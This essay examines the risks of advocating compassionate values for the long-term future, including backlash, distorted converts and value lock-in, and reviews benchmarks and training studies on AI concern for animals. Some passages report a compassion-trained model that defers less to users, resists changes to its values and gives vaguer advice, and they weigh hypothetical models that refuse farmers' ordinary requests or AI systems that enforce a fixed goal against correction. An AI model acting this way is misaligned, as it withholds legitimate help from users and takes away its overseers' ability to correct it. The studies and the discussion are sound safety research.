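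Many plans for improving the distant future depend on detailed predictions, such as which kind of AI will be built and by whom. Baumann thinks moral advocacy has the advantage of depending on only three broad assumptions. The first is that advocating a value leads more people to hold it. The second is that better values lead to better actions, although his wilderness example suggests an exception. The third is that human values have some influence over the future.

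The consequences depend on which assumption fails. If human values have no influence, because an uncontrolled AI or Darwinian competition decides everything, the advocate has wasted her time. If better values don't lead to better actions, her success can do harm, as in a near miss. If advocacy reduces the number of people who hold her values, she has also done harm, which she could have avoided by saying nothing.

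Baumann also thinks a few converts may achieve much of what many would, since slight public concern was enough to bring about measures such as stunning before slaughter. He adds that this requires people to apply their concern consistently. Someone who loves dogs may do nothing for pigs, and a society that cares deeply about familiar animals might still ignore digital minds.

Tomasik's model instead assumes that every new supporter of utilitronium adds as much expected value as the last. That may be right for Bob, who needs control over a large share of the universe's resources, but it is less plausible for an advocate who only wants other people to avoid causing suffering when this takes little sacrifice. She may get most of what she wants from a minority that bargains for protections of this kind, and a minority that has to bargain can't impose a mistaken idea of happiness on everybody.

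The benefits also don't depend entirely on changing the values of the far future. Baumann hopes that advocacy will produce more altruists who can help shape AI and other important technologies over the coming decades. These altruists could have a lasting effect even if public opinion later returned to where it would have been anyway. But the advocate's results would then depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

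### Backlash

A campaign can produce opponents as well as converts. Baumann's example is the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaigning against gay people may have created more activists for gay rights. He is less worried that advocating compassionate values will provoke opposition. Writing in 2017, he saw no movement against effective altruism or against the idea that animals' interests matter. He thinks disagreeing with an idea is different from fighting for its opposite.

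This reassurance is strongest while a movement is small. An essay on the welfare of cattle threatens nobody's income, but a campaign to close ranches gives ranchers a good reason to organise. They may have no wish for cattle to suffer, but if they win a law that keeps inspectors and cameras off their land, cattle may suffer more than they would have without the campaign.

People with nothing to lose financially may react badly too. When a man gives up meat for the animals' sake, his friends may feel they have to meet a higher standard. Some may find it easier to decide he is sanctimonious than to change what they eat.

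Most opposition only reduces an advocate's success. Suppose she wins 100 supporters and each does one unit of good. If opponents undo 60 units, 40 remain, and if they undo all 100, she has wasted her effort. The total is negative only if opponents do more than cancel her supporters' work, for example by repealing protections that existed before she started. Baumann warns against double-counting opposition that cancels a campaign, once as a backlash and again as evidence that advocacy is a zero-sum game.

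Some of the worst reactions may come from people whose values are close to the advocate's. In a 2016 study, Barrett and colleagues examined moral judgement in ten cultures, eight of them traditional small-scale societies. They asked whether circumstances such as self-defence or a mistake about the facts made a harmful act less bad. People did not treat a different moral belief as an excuse in any of the ten cultures. On average, they judged a harmful act more harshly when it was based on such a belief than when it was simply intentional. The study tested only one belief, that hitting a weak person to toughen him up is praiseworthy, so people may react differently to other moral disagreements.

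If they do, Anthony might be angrier with Briana, who clears forests out of compassion, than with a logger who clears them for money. This would be unfortunate, because he is much more likely to reach an agreement with her than with the logger. They both want animals to have good lives, and might agree to study how animals fare in a forest before anyone clears it. If each treats the other as a traitor, they may spend years attacking each other's charities while the logger keeps clearing forests.

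Friendship can cause the opposite mistake. People who admire one another and go to the same conferences may not notice that they want different futures. A negative utilitarian might recruit for a movement for years without asking whether most of its members plan to fill the galaxy with minds. She may be right to stay friends with them, since that makes compromise easier, but she should occasionally check that she isn't working against her own values.

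### How long persuasion lasts

A few experiments have measured how much of a persuasive conversation's effect remains after weeks or months. Most used AI persuaders, which can hold thousands of conversations following the same instructions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers. Among the 2,782 participants who gave new ratings five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, the AI and the canvassers both persuaded people to give more to charity,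 but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of an AI's effect on political attitudes remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by about 60% a month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found about a seventh of the AI's effect at that point. This suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer, although the experiments used different AI models and may not be comparable.

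These were opinions about public policy, and changes in moral values might last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. A chatbot then tried to make them stricter about acts they had rated low and more lenient about acts they had rated high. Among those who returned after two weeks, the average rating had risen from 3.2 to 4.7 for the acts first rated low and fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 for those first rated high. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

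The sample was small and consisted mostly of young people in Hong Kong. The chatbot pushed every rating towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues say that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. Two weeks is still too short to show that the changes would last. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts. An advocate might likewise change someone's opinion of factory farming without changing what he thinks anyone should do about it.

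Changes to general habits of thought may also last for at least two weeks. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people in which a conversation with an AI made participants more willing to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The effect was practically the same 14 days later. This could matter for near misses, because someone who knows she might be mistaken is more likely to listen when an advocate says she has misunderstood.

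None of these experiments measured whether people understood the message correctly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made a larger number of factual claims were more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. This is worrying because a garbled version of an advocate's message may spread just as easily as the correct one.

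Animal charities have a similar measurement problem. They can try to measure whether people eat less meat after reading a leaflet, although even that is difficult. It is much harder to show that these people now care more about chickens, or that their concern will extend to wild animals and digital minds. A diet campaign might spare many animals now and leave values unchanged, in which case it would do little to make either a near miss or a success more likely in the distant future.

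### When converts recruit others

Members of a movement read its books, make friends in it and sometimes build careers around it, so a single conversation is a poor model of a movement. Baumann suggests that an advocate's influence might even grow over time, since new activists can recruit others. In the thread about Tomasik's essay, a participant compared this to an epidemic. A disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average, and a kind habit, such as holding doors open, might spread in the same way.

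A small difference in how many people each convert recruits can decide whether a movement grows or dies out. Suppose each group of converts recruits a new group and then retires. If each convert recruits 1.1 people on average, then after ten rounds there are 2.6 active converts for every one the advocate recruited herself. If each recruits only 0.9, there is about one for every three she recruited.

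But recruits also learn the value from other recruits, who may get it wrong. Suppose 5% of those who learn from someone with the correct version learn a distorted one and pass it on. After ten rounds, the growing movement has about 1.6 correct converts and 1.0 distorted ones for every original convert. If each distorted convert does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good, the movement now does net harm, even though it began by doing good. People would correct some of these errors by reading the original books or arguing with each other, so the real rate could be much lower. The rate would also be lower for a simple practice like holding a door open than for a value like "make as many happy minds as possible", which is harder to copy correctly.

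Accurate and distorted converts may stay active for different lengths of time. If both groups lose interest at the same rate, the benefits and harms shrink together. But Briana spent her career on clearing forests, while many of Anthony's ordinary converts may have signed a petition and forgotten about it. If distorted converts tend to be more committed, they will make up a larger share of the movement as the others leave.

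### From temporary influence to lock-in

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that influence only has to last until somebody gains the means to preserve it. This answers critics of long-term planning, who often argue that the effects of our actions "wash out" because so many other events will affect the future. If an advocate's influence halves every ten years, lock-in after 20 years could make a quarter of it permanent, but lock-in after a century could preserve only about a thousandth.

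Forethought, a research organisation, describes how a dominant government could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it. It would then give the AI control of the police and the army, or ensure that every police and military robot obeyed the same rules. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that no accident could destroy them all. As the AI's successors learned and changed, the government would reload the original AI to check that they still had the same goal.

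This last step would be harmful if the constitution contained a near miss. Suppose it required the state to create as many happy minds as possible but described happiness slightly wrongly. A successor that noticed the mistake and wanted to fix it would fail the check.

Values could also be preserved in less centralised ways. Leaders might stop dying of old age, or copy their minds onto computers. Parents and companies might choose the values of the children and AIs they create. People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious zealot could then make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind. A convert who was proud of a distorted value might do the same, and the advocate could never talk her out of it.

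Lock-in could happen in stages. Leaders who could secure their power for ten years might use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then for forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. It suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have locked in some of their liberal values, if the country develops superintelligence first and builds AI institutions on those values. But the original Constitution also protected slavery, and Americans abolished it only after a civil war. They might never have been able to abolish it if an AI had been enforcing the text of 1789.

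Forethought expects the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate rests on judgement, and Forethought isn't confident that events such as the creation of AI-enforced institutions will happen. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes an earlier book by MacAskill and calls three of the underlying claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity. It also objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. Even people who share an advocate's values might resent this, so an advocate who announces that she is trying to permanently set the values of the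 whole future may provoke more opposition than one who asks for larger cages.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that even under reasonably good conditions, most people are unlikely to converge on wanting to do whatever is best. If people were bound to discover the right values eventually, advocacy would matter less, and so would near misses, as long as nobody locked them in first. But if the paper is right, a good campaign may be needed, and later generations may not repair the damage from a bad one.

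The possibility of lock-in also gives advocates a reason to doubt their own values. Someone who has thought about ethics more carefully than 99.9% of people still has about eight million equals, and many of them disagree with her. She would probably change some of her views if she knew more, so her current values may be close to the ones she would hold after more thought but still slightly wrong. If she spread them successfully, she could cause a near miss. York (2020), in *The Philosopher as Moral Activist*, recommends that philosophers weigh their confidence in an idea against the consequences of publishing it, both if they are right and if they are wrong. Tomasik could still publish a correction to his essay, but a correction would not help after lock-in.

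### Size and sign

To see how these factors affect the result, suppose a campaign wins 100 accurate converts, who each do 1 unit of good, and 5 distorted ones, who each do 10 units of harm. These numbers are also invented.

| What happens | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays active and nobody objects | 100 − 50 | +50 |
| Only a tenth of each group stays active | 10 − 5 | +5 |
| Opponents undo 40 units of good | 60 − 50 | +10 |
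| Opponents undo 60 units of good | 40 − 50 | −10 |
| 14% of accurate converts and half of distorted ones stay active | 14 − 25 | −11 |
| Lock-in makes the first result last 1,000 times as long | 50 × 1,000 | +50,000 |
| Lock-in does the same to the uneven result | −11 × 1,000 | −11,000 |

Lock-in and even fading change only the size of the effect. Opposition and uneven fading can change its sign, and moderate opposition is enough here because the distorted converts have already cancelled half of the good. An advocate who knew only that 16 of her 105 converts were still active after a year would not know which row applied to her. She would have to ask them what they now believed and what they were doing about it.

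## Choosing which values to advocate, to whom and how

An advocate who asks her converts what they believe will learn which parts of her message people tend to forget. She can then choose a message that does less harm when people remember only part of it.

### Which value

Baumann lists five values that people could advocate: concern for all sentient beings, consequentialism (judging acts only by their outcomes), a specific ethical view such as giving priority to suffering, general altruism, and the idea that people should reduce s-risks. He thinks much more research is needed to find out which would reduce suffering most. The answer depends partly on how each value would influence events that nobody has foreseen.

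A specific view has the advantage of being rare. Baumann thinks Tomasik and the philosopher Peter Singer had so much influence because they were early advocates of their causes. But a specific view can backfire badly when people only half understand it. Someone might learn that suffering matters most without learning why killing people is a terrible way to reduce it. They might then announce that a painless end to all life would be good, and scare others away from the subject. Similarly, a convert to consequentialism who learns that only outcomes count, but not how badly people predict them, can justify almost any lie.

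A wider moral circle is easier to explain, but it only specifies who matters, not what is good for those included. People who buy caged sparrows to free them, for example, already have sparrows in their moral circle. Anthis and his critics disagree about whether wider circles would also lead people to create too many minds.

Baumann points out that general altruism can be neutral about whose welfare counts and how many beings should exist. A new altruist will therefore answer these questions with whatever he already believed. Suppose he gives fish no weight and pays for fish farms to feed poor families. By an animal advocate's standards, he may have done more harm than if he had spent the money on himself. In SignFlip, however, promoting altruism adds little risk, because most people already value it to some degree.

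The case for reducing s-risks includes factual claims as well as values, since people have to accept that such outcomes aren't as improbable as they sound. Someone who remembers how horrific these outcomes would be but forgets their probabilities might support any drastic measure meant to prevent them.

Cooperation isn't on Baumann's list, but in his 2016 report for the Foundational Research Institute, Gloor recommends promoting it. He imagines an AI that aims to create as much happiness as possible and ignores other views. It might create suffering minds as workers because avoiding this would use resources that could go to happy minds. If its goals also included compromise, it might prevent most of this suffering while giving up only a modest share of the happy minds, no more than 15% in his illustration. A half-understood version of cooperation would cover only those who can bargain, so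 two governments could divide a galaxy fairly between them and still fill both halves with factory farms.

Baumann expects advocates to promote several of these values together, partly because people who adopt one often go on to read about another. Combining them could prevent some of the failures, since someone who cares about both suffering and cooperation is less likely to want to end the world and more likely to consider the chickens' interests when bargaining. But a longer message is more likely to be distorted as people pass it on. If each of three parts has an 80% chance of surviving a retelling, all three survive only about half the time. An advocate should therefore ask how much harm each part would do on its own, and teach the safest part first. Cooperation should come before concern for suffering, because cooperation alone leaves the chickens roughly where they were, while concern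 for suffering could be dangerous without it.

### The public or researchers

Baumann thinks advocacy needs relatively many people to be effective, whereas few people work on the technical side of new technologies such as AI. He tentatively agrees that shaping technology directly would achieve more, if someone could find a reliably good way to do it. He also considers whether technology drives values. For example, slavery may have ended because industry made it obsolete, with abolitionists playing little part. But he argues that values also influence technology, as when concern for animals speeds up the development of cultured meat. He suggests combining the two approaches by influencing the values of the people who shape technology.

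Tomasik similarly writes on Reducing Suffering that concern for suffering is probably good among people who can study near misses, but less clearly good when written into an AI. He doesn't explain the difference at length, but one reason is that a researcher who learns her work could backfire will want to change it because she remembers its purpose, whereas an AI with a reversed goal would keep pursuing it. He also thinks someone worried about near misses can probably do more by promoting research on avoiding them, including hyperexistential separation, than by pushing for more or less alignment research in general.

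Persuading researchers has its own risk, because an engineer who misunderstands an advocate may train a model on the wrong values. That could do more harm than a member of the public signing the wrong petition after a similar misunderstanding. Researchers are easier to question, though, since there are fewer of them and they usually document their work.

### Measuring concern for animals in AI

Advocates can also try to change AI systems directly, through the text and instructions that developers give them. To see whether this works, they need to measure a model's concern for animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, later renamed ANIMA, asks a language model 26 questions, such as how a city should move a colony of foxes. A second model marks each answer as a pass or a fail on whichever of 13 criteria apply. The criteria include noticing harms that the question doesn't mention, giving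 advice that people can act on, and not extending concern to things that plainly can't feel. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.65.

One of the published examples suggests how such a test could encourage a near miss. Asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Haiku chose the boar because losing it would do more ecological damage. The judge failed this answer as prejudiced, but passed one from Google's Gemini that left the choice to the user's ethical framework. A reader objected that species can be a reasonable guide, since an octopus and a shrimp differ in ways that matter morally. One of the developers answered that many AIs rank dogs above pigs for no good reason. Both have a point, but a model trained to maximize this score might refuse to distinguish between an octopus and a shrimp. Sentient Futures itself warns that some of the criteria conflict and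 that a perfect score isn't the ideal.

The scores are also hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* tested an open model, Qwen3-32B, under different instructions. The model should have scored close to 0 when told to act as a follower of Descartes who believes that animals are machines without minds, and close to 1 when told to oppose discrimination against animals. The actual scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84. Without either instruction, the model scored 0.79, although it often recommended using animals for food and clothing without mentioning their interests. The test ranked the versions of the model correctly, so it can show that a model has improved, but not by how much.

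A model's answers may also differ from its behaviour. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* notes that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals, because that is the expected answer. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tractors. When an animal blocks the way, driving over it uses no extra fuel, while going around it usually uses 2 units out of about 200. When the instructions asked for moral behaviour but didn't mention animals, kill rates ranged from 0.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8% for its older GPT-4o mini. Hitting rocks would have damaged the tractor, and all nine models avoided nearly every one, so they understood the controls.

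This concern depended heavily on the instructions. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the request for moral behaviour, all six reasoning models in that comparison killed more than 84% of the animals in their way. Even when the request was included, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3% to 18%.

GPT-5.6 Sol spared nearly all the animals, but it also spared the hay bales, and its messages gave financial reasons. A model that acts to protect a farmer's property has no obvious reason to spare an animal that eats his crops, so a low number of dead animals isn't enough to call this a success. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farmed ones.

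### Training concern into a model

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, more compassionate. They had another AI write nearly 3,000 fictional memos, research abstracts and news articles. In these documents, institutions found that attention to animal welfare produced better results, and that helpful, harmless and honest AIs naturally developed empathy for non-human beings. A model trained on the documents scored 76.8% on ANIMA, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions with compassionate answers. However, the first model was trained on about 27 times as much text about compassion, so the type of text may not explain the gap.

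The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider because doing so benefits them, and never stated that the model should care about animals. This could be a weakness, because it teaches welfare as a means to other goals instead of as a value in itself. A model that learned "attention to welfare improves crop yields" might stop considering welfare when ignoring it gave better yields.

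The advantage over question-and-answer training disappeared after 5,000 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals. Some of the effect lasted, though, since after the same amount of ordinary training, a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7%, compared with 44.8% for one trained on similar documents about dense cities. The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a compassion-trained model that scored 60.2%. Training it on 5,000 general examples of helpful answers cut the score to 35.7%, but the same number of coding examples left it at 65.2%, not significantly different from the original score. Developers who train commercial chatbots to be helpful may therefore remove much of what an advocate has added.

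None of these studies tested directly for near misses, which would require comparing a compassionate model with an indifferent one to see whether the compassionate one ever does more harm to animals. The closest evidence comes from additional results in Brazilek and Tidmarsh. Their compassion-trained model deferred less to human users than a model trained on documents about cities, and was more reluctant to accept deals that would change its values. They say this could be good or bad, depending on whether the model's values are good. The two models did not differ in this way on a standard test of willingness to accept correction, but if the effect is real, it would make a near miss harder to fix. The compassionate model also gave advice that was harder to act on, perhaps because it preferred not to engage with questions in which animals might be harmed.

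A proper test could give both models the budget of a simulated animal charity to spend. Some options would sound kind but do harm, such as buying caged birds to release them. The researchers would count how many animals suffered under each model.

### What developers publish

Some developers publish the values they want their models to have, as Anthropic does for its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, also wrote about the fragility of values. The constitution includes the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among many values for Claude to weigh. Advocates can build on this, but it leaves open how Claude should weigh a farmer's income against the lives of a million aphids.

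Anthropic mostly prefers broad principles to specific rules, because models can apply rules poorly in situations that nobody anticipated. "Free caged animals" is such a rule. But a principle such as "care about welfare" leaves more room for a model to misunderstand what welfare is. Anthropic also keeps a few fixed rules for especially high-stakes behaviour. An advocate could ask for a similar combination, such as broad concern for sentient beings and a fixed rule against creating large numbers of them without human approval. The rule would guard against MisconfiguredMinds even if the model misunderstood the principle.

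Anthropic also expects to revise the document. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* reproduces a passage in which Anthropic says parts of its current thinking may later look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong". This is reassuring if an advocate's wording is a near miss, because it may be corrected, but a good wording may also be replaced.

An AI that accepts correction may be safer than one that acts forcefully on its own view of ethics, because people can still correct it if its view is slightly wrong. But people who don't care about insects may never make the correction an insect advocate hopes for.

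### Arguments or promotion

Baumann distinguishes two effects of advocacy: it can help people reach the position they would hold after thinking about it, or it can simply promote the advocate's position. Christiano worries that groups will waste their effort cancelling each other out, and Baumann thinks only promotion raises this worry. For example, giving the best arguments on both sides of whether insects feel pain helps even people who decide that insects don't, while repeating "Insects suffer" on billboards mostly helps the advocate's own side.

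Arguments also make some misunderstandings less likely. A person needs to know why an advocate opposes cages, not just her slogan, to work out that she would also oppose catching wild birds in order to free them. But arguments give the advocate less control over what people conclude. Briana reached her view of forests by reasoning from concern for animals, and a simpler campaign to "save the forest" would never have led her to it.

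Whether this counts against arguments depends on how sure the advocate is of her conclusion. If she might be wrong about forests, she should want to hear from Briana. If she is right, she needs to include the arguments for that conclusion and not rely on compassion alone. Baumann also warns that people often keep the first values they encounter or copy those of someone they respect. So a famous advocate may promote her values even when she thinks she is only offering arguments.

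Compromise requires less persuasion because neither group has to convert the other. Suppose conservationists want to keep a marsh, and advocates for wild animals want to drain it because they think most of the animals there have bad lives. The two groups could agree to keep the marsh and pay for research on reducing disease among its animals. This would also preserve the marsh if the advocates are wrong about the animals' lives.

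### Designs that fail without great suffering

Gloor's main proposal goes further, because it doesn't require people to agree on what a good future would be. He recommends "fail-safe" work on AI, meaning work that reduces the suffering an AI would cause if people failed to control it. He thinks this may be easier than getting everything right, since avoiding a range of terrible outcomes takes less precision than achieving one excellent outcome. He also expects that people with almost any values would either support this work or not object to it.

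He suggests first solving the problems that could cause the worst near misses, so that further progress in alignment doesn't move AI into the dangerous middle of Tomasik's curve. Researchers could compare ways of giving an AI its values by asking how bad the outcome would be if each one failed at its weakest point. For example, they could ask whether it is more dangerous to write down an explicit goal or to have the AI work out what people would want.

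Another idea is a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that would take over if the AI's main goal failed certain safety checks. Gloor says the difficulty would be choosing checks that people with different values could accept and making sure they worked at the right moment. For early experiments, he suggests "dummy goals" that are easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and that would lead to a decent outcome if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful.

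Another part of his report suggests that a modest goal isn't always safe. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible gives up paperclips whenever it spends resources on anything else. An AI that only wants to protect one paperclip has almost no better use for a galaxy's resources, so it might use them to simulate possible enemies in great detail, and the simulated minds might suffer. A simple backup goal, such as keeping one greenhouse at 20 degrees, could have the same problem. A safer backup would also limit the resources the AI could use, or make it shut down.

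Fail-safe work has an advantage over spreading a rare value, because it doesn't need to add concern for a new kind of victim to the AI's goal. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as terrible. If the designers give insects no weight, they may consider a failure graceful even if it fills a planet with suffering insects.

### Whether more reflection is safe

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo later published online, argues that careful reflection could end in disaster, even though it seems like the safest value to spread because people who keep thinking can correct their other mistakes. The danger is a "trap", a value system that is both viral and bad. A value system is viral if a person who merely considers it has a more than 50% chance of adopting it permanently, and bad if it is at most 1% as good as the values she would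 reach through perfect reflection.

A simple example is a value system that forbids its followers to consider any other. Today such systems don't keep their followers very reliably, because people often listen to other ideas even when they think they shouldn't. The author expects this to change if technology gives people more control over minds. A superintelligent AI could also test ideas on simulated people until it found extremely persuasive ones, and there is little reason to think the most persuasive values would also be the best.

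People therefore need to consider many value systems to find a good one, but each new one might be a trap. Suppose one in a thousand is a trap, and each trap captures half of those who consider it. Someone who considers ten has about a 0.5% chance of being captured, while someone who considers a thousand has about a 39% chance. A duty to listen to every new idea would make capture more likely, but without such a duty, people might settle on their final values too early.

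One proposal is for an AI to simulate a person's reaction to an argument and check whether it convinces her for good reasons or by exploiting a flaw in her brain. Another is to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that might let someone show that a value system has a desirable property without revealing the system itself. MacAskill suggested trying many designs for reflection in different parts of the universe. Even if only 10% of the designs led to good values, trade between the parts might still satisfy those values to a large extent everywhere. But this requires people in traps to be willing to trade, and a value system that forbids its followers to consider other views might also forbid them to bargain.

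For now, an advocate has little reason to fear that encouraging reflection will lead people into a trap in this strict sense. In a weaker and fairly common version, a convert reads only the movement's own books and mistakes this for reflection. The advocate can reduce this risk by recommending her best critics and by asking people to wait before they commit their careers or money. She should also read those critics and wait before making such commitments herself, because a value that tells people to spread it tends to have many advocates whether or not it is good.

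### A campaign for insects

Suppose an advocate wants AI developers to build models that take insect welfare into account. She could ask for a strong version, in which the model gives insect welfare substantial weight in everything it does. Or she could ask for a tie-breaker, in which the model recommends the option that is better for insects when two ways of doing a job are about equally good for the user.

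**Reversal.** SignFlip mainly concerns a future AI that takes its values from today's models or their developers. In the earlier reversal model, the strong version would do harm if the chance of a reversal exceeded about 3 in 10 million. A reversed tie-breaker would choose the worse option for insects in close cases, but it would give the AI little reason to create insects and torment them. Suppose the tie-breaker adds 0.001 of the maximum harm to a reversed future, compared with 0.999 for the strong version, and provides a tenth of the benefit in an ordinary future. The threshold then rises to about 3 in 100,000, a hundred times as high. These figures depend on the rule staying a tie-breaker and not growing into a general goal.

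**Faulty execution.** In one ANIMA question, a farmer with an aphid outbreak on 1,200 acres of corn asks how to plan a long-lasting spray. A good answer would help with the spraying and might suggest treating only the affected fields. A model that cared about insects in the wrong way might refuse to help, recommend a poison that killed fewer aphids but more slowly, or even recommend spraying everything on the grounds that most insects have bad lives. The advocate has to decide before the campaign starts whether she thinks an insect's life is usually worth living, because otherwise she won't know which of these answers is a failure.

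**Expected value.** Suppose she thinks insects' lives are worth living, and the model changes what 100 out of every 1,000 farmers do. Eighty of them spray less, and each spares a million insects. The other 20 get a lecture instead of useful advice, give up on the model and spray more than they need to, each killing an extra three million. The campaign saves a net 80 − 60 = 20 million insects. If 30 farmers get the lecture and only 70 spray less, it kills a net 90 − 70 = 20 million. Changing ten answers out of a thousand is enough to reverse the result, so the developer should measure the quality of the advice before releasing the model. Nobody can measure the chance of a distant reversal this way, which is another reason to prefer the tie-breaker.

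**Persistence.** The effect of a single batch of training documents may not last through the developer's later training, as the experiments with Llama suggest. A sentence in a published document might last longer, but it may not affect a model's behavior once the model's instructions are about how the tractor works. The advocate would probably achieve more by persuading the developer to test how every new model treats insects, both in its answers and in simulated tasks. Repeated tests would also reveal a near miss while the developer could still correct it.

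On these guesses, the tie-breaker is worth trying but the strong version isn't. The advocate should write down in advance what would change her mind, because she will be tempted to explain away bad news once developers start agreeing with her.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Farmers get more refusals or vaguer advice | Ask the developer to fix those answers before extending the training |
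| The model spares insects only when its instructions mention morality | Stop treating good test scores as success |
| The model spares insects and hay bales for the same reason | Find out what it has learned to value |
| Critics persuade the developer to drop concern for all animals | Withdraw the request and help restore the earlier protections |
| The model proposes breeding insects or clearing their habitats for their own good | Suspend the campaign until someone can explain why |
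| The model resists changes to how it treats insects | Stop the campaign and ask the developer to reverse the training |
| The developer plans to put a precise measure of insect suffering into a goal that nobody can later change | Oppose the plan, even though it gives insects more weight |
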